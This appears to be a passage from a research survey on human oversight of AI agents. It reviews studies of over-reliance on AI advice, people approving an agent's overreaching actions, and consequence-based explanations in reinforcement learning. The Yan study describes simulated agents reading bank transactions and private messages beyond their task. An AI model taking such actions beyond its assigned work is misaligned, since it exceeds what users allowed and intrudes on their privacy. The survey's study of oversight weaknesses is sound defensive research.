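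For the same reason, over-reliance, which means accepting advice one should have rejected, is easier to measure in diagnosis. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Micocci and colleagues (2021) in which 50 general practitioners received AI advice on skin conditions. Only 10 per cent of them disagreed when the advice was wrong.

Explanations have not reliably prevented this. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues (2021), explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations when choosing antidepressants. Shafti and colleagues (2022) found that people outside medicine followed AI advice more closely when it came with an explanation, and that the quality of the explanation made no difference. They may have treated the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. An overseer who did the same with an attribution would block fewer actions without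 getting any better at choosing which ones to block.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

People without specialist training now face similar choices when software agents ask permission to send messages, spend money or read private files. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

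One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. People in the third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things, choosing for each kind whether the agent should go ahead, ask or never act.

| Design | Participants | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
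|---|---|---|
| User decides on every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| User writes standing rules | 35 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

People who approved actions one by one let through two in five of the actions they had not asked for, and nearly all the necessary ones. The standing rules did worse mainly because people avoided firm decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that came back to them for approval. Some participants had changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 overreaching actions they had earlier said the agent should never take.

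Not every approval was a mistake, because Yan counted any action the assigned task did not require as overreach, even one the user might welcome. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would find helpful. Without that action, the share of overreach they approved falls from 40 to 32 per cent. Approvals of more intrusive actions are harder to explain this way. For example, 12 of the 34 let the agent read their private messages.

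The doctors in the simulated ward caught a larger share of bad actions than Yan's participants did, but this does not show that experts are better overseers. The doctors judged extreme doses in their own field, while Yan's participants judged everyday actions that were often only slightly out of place. The simulated day also involved no real money or private data, so Yan's participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts.

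People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, even though the standing rules let through about 20 percentage points more overreach than individual approval. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount of money involved. Yan did not vary these descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have refused more overreaching actions if they had known more about their consequences.

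## Explanations that describe consequences

The overseer at the depot could decide whether to veto the action from a single line: "Go: stranded at step five, −10. Charge first: late delivery, +6." Adding a charger to the route would change this line but not the behaviour attribution. Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation that provide some or all of this information. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts 16 works that describe the future states an action is expected to lead to and 10 that describe the future rewards.

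Suppose the robot's designers give +10 for a delivery, −4 if the parcel is late and −10 if the robot is stranded. These rewards add up to the returns used so far. The table shows what each kind of explanation would display when the charge is low, the parcel is urgent and the route has no charger, assuming all the explanation's estimates are accurate.

| Explanation | If the robot goes | If it charges first |
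|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Stranding −10 | Delivery +10, lateness −4 |
| Action value split by time | −10 at step five | +6 at step five |
| Intended-outcome map | Stranded on the route | Charging, then a late delivery |
| Contrastive rollouts | A simulated run that ends on the route | A simulated run that ends at the customer's door |
| Critical-state score | 8 | 8 |

### Splitting the action value by type of reward

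In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate action value Q_c for each type of reward c, and these add up to its ordinary Q. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare two actions by subtracting one set of values from the other:

$$\Delta_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) - Q_c(s,b)$$

The value of going differs from the value of charging first by −10 for delivery, +4 for lateness and −10 for stranding, which add up to the value gap of −16. With a charger on the route, only the +4 for lateness remains.

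For agents with many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a shorter explanation that lists the fewest advantages of the better action needed to outweigh all its disadvantages. Avoiding a stranding (+10) is enough to outweigh the lateness (−4), so this explanation could leave out the delivery. The overseer would still learn which action is better, but the loss from going would look smaller than it is.

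The separate values also let her apply her own priorities. If she considers a stranding three times as bad as the designers did, she can triple the value for stranding and add up the values again. The result is exact for a fixed policy, because all the values assume the same later actions. But she can't add a consequence that the designers left out, such as a blocked fire exit.

Some training methods produce misleading values. HRA, an earlier method, learns each value as if the agent would devote all its later actions to that one type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid with gold, cliffs and a treasure that ended the game. Directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall. It valued gold as if it would later fetch the gold, and treasure as if it would later take the treasure, so waiting seemed better than finishing. Their method updates every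 value using the action that is best overall. They proved that it converges to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table, and a neural-network version came close to the exact values in the grid.

Decomposition can also reveal faults that a single Q doesn't show. In a lunar lander simulation, the extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the pad, almost entirely determined the agent's choices. The penalty for crashing had little influence even near the ground. An HRA agent had large positive values for some penalties, though a penalty's true value can't be positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the training software. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value function together.

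*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people without training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and saw saliency maps, bars showing the predicted reward of each type, both or neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions. People who saw both gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Across all groups, the reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012), while the evidence for an effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

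Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates included penalties for harming friendly units, although the agent avoided attacking them whenever it could. The penalties came from random actions during training, which the agent no longer took.

Understanding the agent did not reliably help people predict its decisions. At 3 of the 14 decisions, the group that saw both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the group that saw neither made the most accurate. Some people who saw both complained that there was too much information.

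### Splitting it by time

An action value can also be split by when the rewards arrive. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, combine the two splits:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_k \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_{t,k} \mid s,a\bigr]$$

where r is the reward of type k that arrives t steps later. Their system uses language models to answer an operator's questions about an agent. One model rewrites the reward function so that it returns each type separately, and a simulator then runs the policy forward. The agent needs no retraining, but the method does need a simulator.

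At the depot, this split would distinguish a single loss of 10 at step five from a loss of 2 at each of five steps. A certain loss of 10 at step five would still look the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 at that step, because both average −10. In *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) also estimate how confident the agent is of receiving each reward. Retraining Atari agents to provide these estimates had little effect on how well the agents played. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) similarly explain an action by its expected outcomes at each future step.

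Discounting makes later losses look smaller on such a chart. Kim and colleagues tested their system on a controller for four connected water tanks, with 20-second steps and a discount factor of 0.9. With these settings, a reward a little over seven minutes away counts about 10 per cent as much as an immediate one. The chart could show undiscounted amounts instead.

The best language model chose the right kind of explanation for 97.5 per cent of 90 example questions. This shows that the system can interpret questions, but Kim and colleagues evaluated the explanations themselves only qualitatively, without a user study.

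### The future states behind an action value

Rewards alone may not show how the agent will obtain them. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) give an example in which two routes earn the same reward of 2. The action values at the start are equal, so they don't show which route the agent will take.

Their solution is to record the expected future states during training. For each state and action, a map H holds the discounted number of times the agent should later visit every other state and take each action there. Whenever training updates Q, the same rule updates H:

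$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a') - H(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here α is the learning rate, **1** adds one visit to the current state and action, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action with the highest Q in s′. If both tables start at zero, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q, so the map fully accounts for where the agent's estimate came from.

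When the estimate is wrong, the map helps show why. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its map overestimated the probability of going bust after taking another card, which explained why the agent stopped too early. A simulation would have shown the real odds, but not the error in the agent's estimate.

The same comparison would help at the depot if the charger on the route closed after training. The robot's map would still include a stop at the charger, so an overseer who knew about the closure could see that the plan would fail.

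However, designers have to build the map during training, so most existing agents don't have one. The exact match with Q holds only for tables, not for neural networks. A map over every possible state is practical only for small problems, such as Taxi with its 500 states. Yau and colleagues suggest using a few human concepts instead of states, but they did not test this or run a user study.

### Simulating both actions

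A contrastive rollout simulates the consequences of both the proposed action and an alternative. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa et al., 2018) lets the user specify the alternative. In its example, an agent must cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster, and the user asks why it does not go right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method raises the values of the actions in the question so that the agent follows the suggested route for a while, then simulates both routes. If no simulator exists, a separate model learns to predict the next state. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "in the forest", and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur on only one of the routes.

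In a pilot study, 82 people read examples of explanations that describe consequences. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole policy to those of a single action, but the study did not measure decisions.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested rollouts shown as videos. The agents drove on a simulated motorway, with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and staying in the right-hand lane. Each video showed the agent's car and a second car that first took the agent's second-best action and then followed the same policy for seven steps. Participants were asked which of two rewards mattered more to the agent. The table gives the share of correct answers.

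| Explanation | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | Not tested |
| Rollout videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, because everyone saw the combination last, but in the first each person saw only one type of explanation. Amitai and colleagues also found that 53 per cent of people in the second study ranked the combination lowest, even though it helped them most.

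These results are encouraging for explanations that describe consequences, but the task was to identify an agent's preferences, and an overseer can know exactly what a robot prefers without knowing whether its next action is safe.

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found in a user study that people often preferred complete explanations to ones that gave only the differences between two outcomes. The complete explanations were never worse, at least when they were reasonably short.

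### How the alternative changes the result

A rollout can show the wrong alternative to the proposed action. Amitai and colleagues used the agent's second-best action by default. If the robot could also leave by another road, that might be its second choice, and both videos would end with a stranded robot. The overseer would see no reason for a veto, although charging first would have earned +6.

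The agent can also undo a single change. Amitai and colleagues first selected scenes where the action values differed most, but the two videos were almost identical because the agent quickly returned to its original path. So they switched to scenes where the videos' final states differed most in value. At the depot, the robot would undo a one-step wait in the same way.

The alternative should therefore be the overseer's actual fallback, continued for as long as the overseer would continue it. Kim and colleagues let operators specify such an alternative by holding an action for a chosen period or describing a different control rule, which a language model turns into code. A second model checks the code because the first sometimes writes a rule the operator did not ask for.

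A simulation can also be too short or too long. A four-step rollout at the depot would show the robot driving normally, because it doesn't get stranded until step five. Amitai and colleagues warn that longer videos increasingly reflect later decisions instead of the one being explained.

### Long forecasts and rare disasters

Simulations that use a learned model become less reliable with every step. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and any error reverses the forecast. Its forecast for step five will be right 77 per cent of the time. If a charger is as likely as not, a forecast must be right 80 per cent of the time to change the overseer's decision, so this one would not help her. A model that was right 98 per cent of the time at each step would be right 90 per cent of the time at step five, but only 36 per cent at step fifty.

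Even with a perfect simulator, a small sample of runs can miss rare events. Suppose leaving with a low charge usually earns 10 points, but one trip in a hundred causes a fire that loses 2,000. The expected return is about −10, yet there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 simulated trips will include no fire. The overseer would need about 300 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The main version of Van der Waa and colleagues' method would never show the fire, because it follows the most probable next state at every step.

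One response is to estimate the risk separately. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) trains one value function for the task reward and another for the penalties for breaking safety rules. It attaches both estimates to a graph that summarises the policy, with groups of similar states as nodes and actions as arrows.

In a test of this, 270 people watched an agent steer past obstacles towards a goal while an attacker interfered with its actions. Participants said what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the average share of correct answers for agents with and without a safety mechanism.

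| Explanation | Unprotected agents | Protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and risk estimates | 48% | 69% |
| Policy graph | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, which most needed an overseer. When people had only the estimates to pick the safer of two agents, between 40 and 93 per cent chose correctly, depending on the safety mechanism.

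The graph's risk estimates were rough. Shefin and colleagues compared them with estimates for the agent's actual policy and report normalised errors of 33 to 63 per cent, though the paper's introduction mentions only the lowest figure.

They also use the risk estimate as an automatic veto, which replaces any action above a chosen risk level with one from a safer policy. One reason for a person to still read the estimate is that the veto depends only on the risk of the proposed action. It would block the robot's action even if the fallback were more dangerous, and a person could notice that.

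### Why an agent's own estimates support its proposals

Many agents always choose the action with the highest Q, so they never estimate that a fallback is better than the action they propose. An explanation that shows only the Q-values of the two actions will therefore always favour letting the proposed action go ahead, even when those estimates are badly wrong.

A robot of this kind that trained before the charger on its route closed would still estimate +10 for going with a low charge and +6 for charging first. Splitting these totals by type of reward is more useful, because it shows an estimate of zero for stranding. An overseer who knows that the charger has closed can recognise the zero as a mistake, but the breakdown will give any other overseer a clear, detailed and false reason to approve the trip.

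She therefore needs a second forecast that does not come from the agent's Q, such as a simulation with an up-to-date map. She has a reason to look further if the two disagree, but even if they agree, both may rely on the same outdated information.

### Finding the decisions that matter most

No one can examine forecasts for every action, so some methods select the states where the choice of action matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

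$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and t is a chosen threshold. Without a charger on the route, the score at the depot is 6 − (−2) = 8 when the charge is low and 10 − 8 = 2 when it is high. The overseer would know to concentrate on departures with a low charge.

Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing critical states helps people decide when to take control. They trained two policies for a simulated car, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. Sixty people saw either ten critical states from each policy, ten random states or a one-minute drive. They then looked at new situations and rated how likely they would be to take over. Only those who had seen the critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take over from the worse policy (p = 0.001).

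This is one of the few experiments on explanations of consequences in which the participants' task resembles a veto. But it used still pictures, and people who had seen critical states were also less likely to take over from either policy. That is an improvement only if the policies deserved the extra trust. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps and the worse one about once every 640.

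In an earlier Pong experiment with 72 people, participants trusted the agent much less when one of the critical states showed it making a wrong move, but their reported trust did not fall when an important state was missing from the set. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that does not recognise a danger will leave it out of the set. The robot that expects to find a charger has a score of only 2 in every state, so a low charge would not stand out.

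Policy summaries use the same idea to show an agent's general behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, selects short scenes around the states where the choice of action makes the most difference to the agent's Q-values. Huber combined these summaries with explanations of single decisions in three user studies and concluded that the summaries helped people understand agents and trust them appropriately. Reward decomposition, which is part of how the agent computes its values, worked better than explanations added afterwards, such as saliency maps. Huber also suggests that saliency maps alone may not be a suitable final explanation for users.

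Summaries of an agent's behavior are useful for deciding whether to keep it in service. They show how it acted in selected past situations, so they can't replace a forecast for the robot that is about to leave.

### Using attribution to check a forecast

Attribution is more useful when it is applied to a forecast of consequences instead of the action. Suppose the overseer sees that going has a predicted stranding loss of −10. Without a charger on the route, this prediction is −10 when the charge is low and 0 when it is high, for an average of −5 over the four states. The charge therefore gets an attribution of −5 and the parcel gets 0. She knows from this that the forecast depends on the battery reading, so she can check the gauge before she blocks the trip.

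The scores can also help reveal a bad forecast. The robot that expects to find a charger predicts zero stranding loss in every state, so its battery charge gets a score of zero. A stranding forecast that does not depend on the battery should make her suspicious, even if she has not heard that the charger is closed.

Anderson and colleagues built their display this way, with a separate saliency map for each type of predicted reward. At one decision, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted the wrong move. Some people who also saw the maps predicted the right one, and their comments mentioned the agent's own health, which the bars did not show. Towers and colleagues go further by measuring how much each input matters to the rewards expected at each future time. For the robot, this measurement could link the battery reading to the loss at step five.
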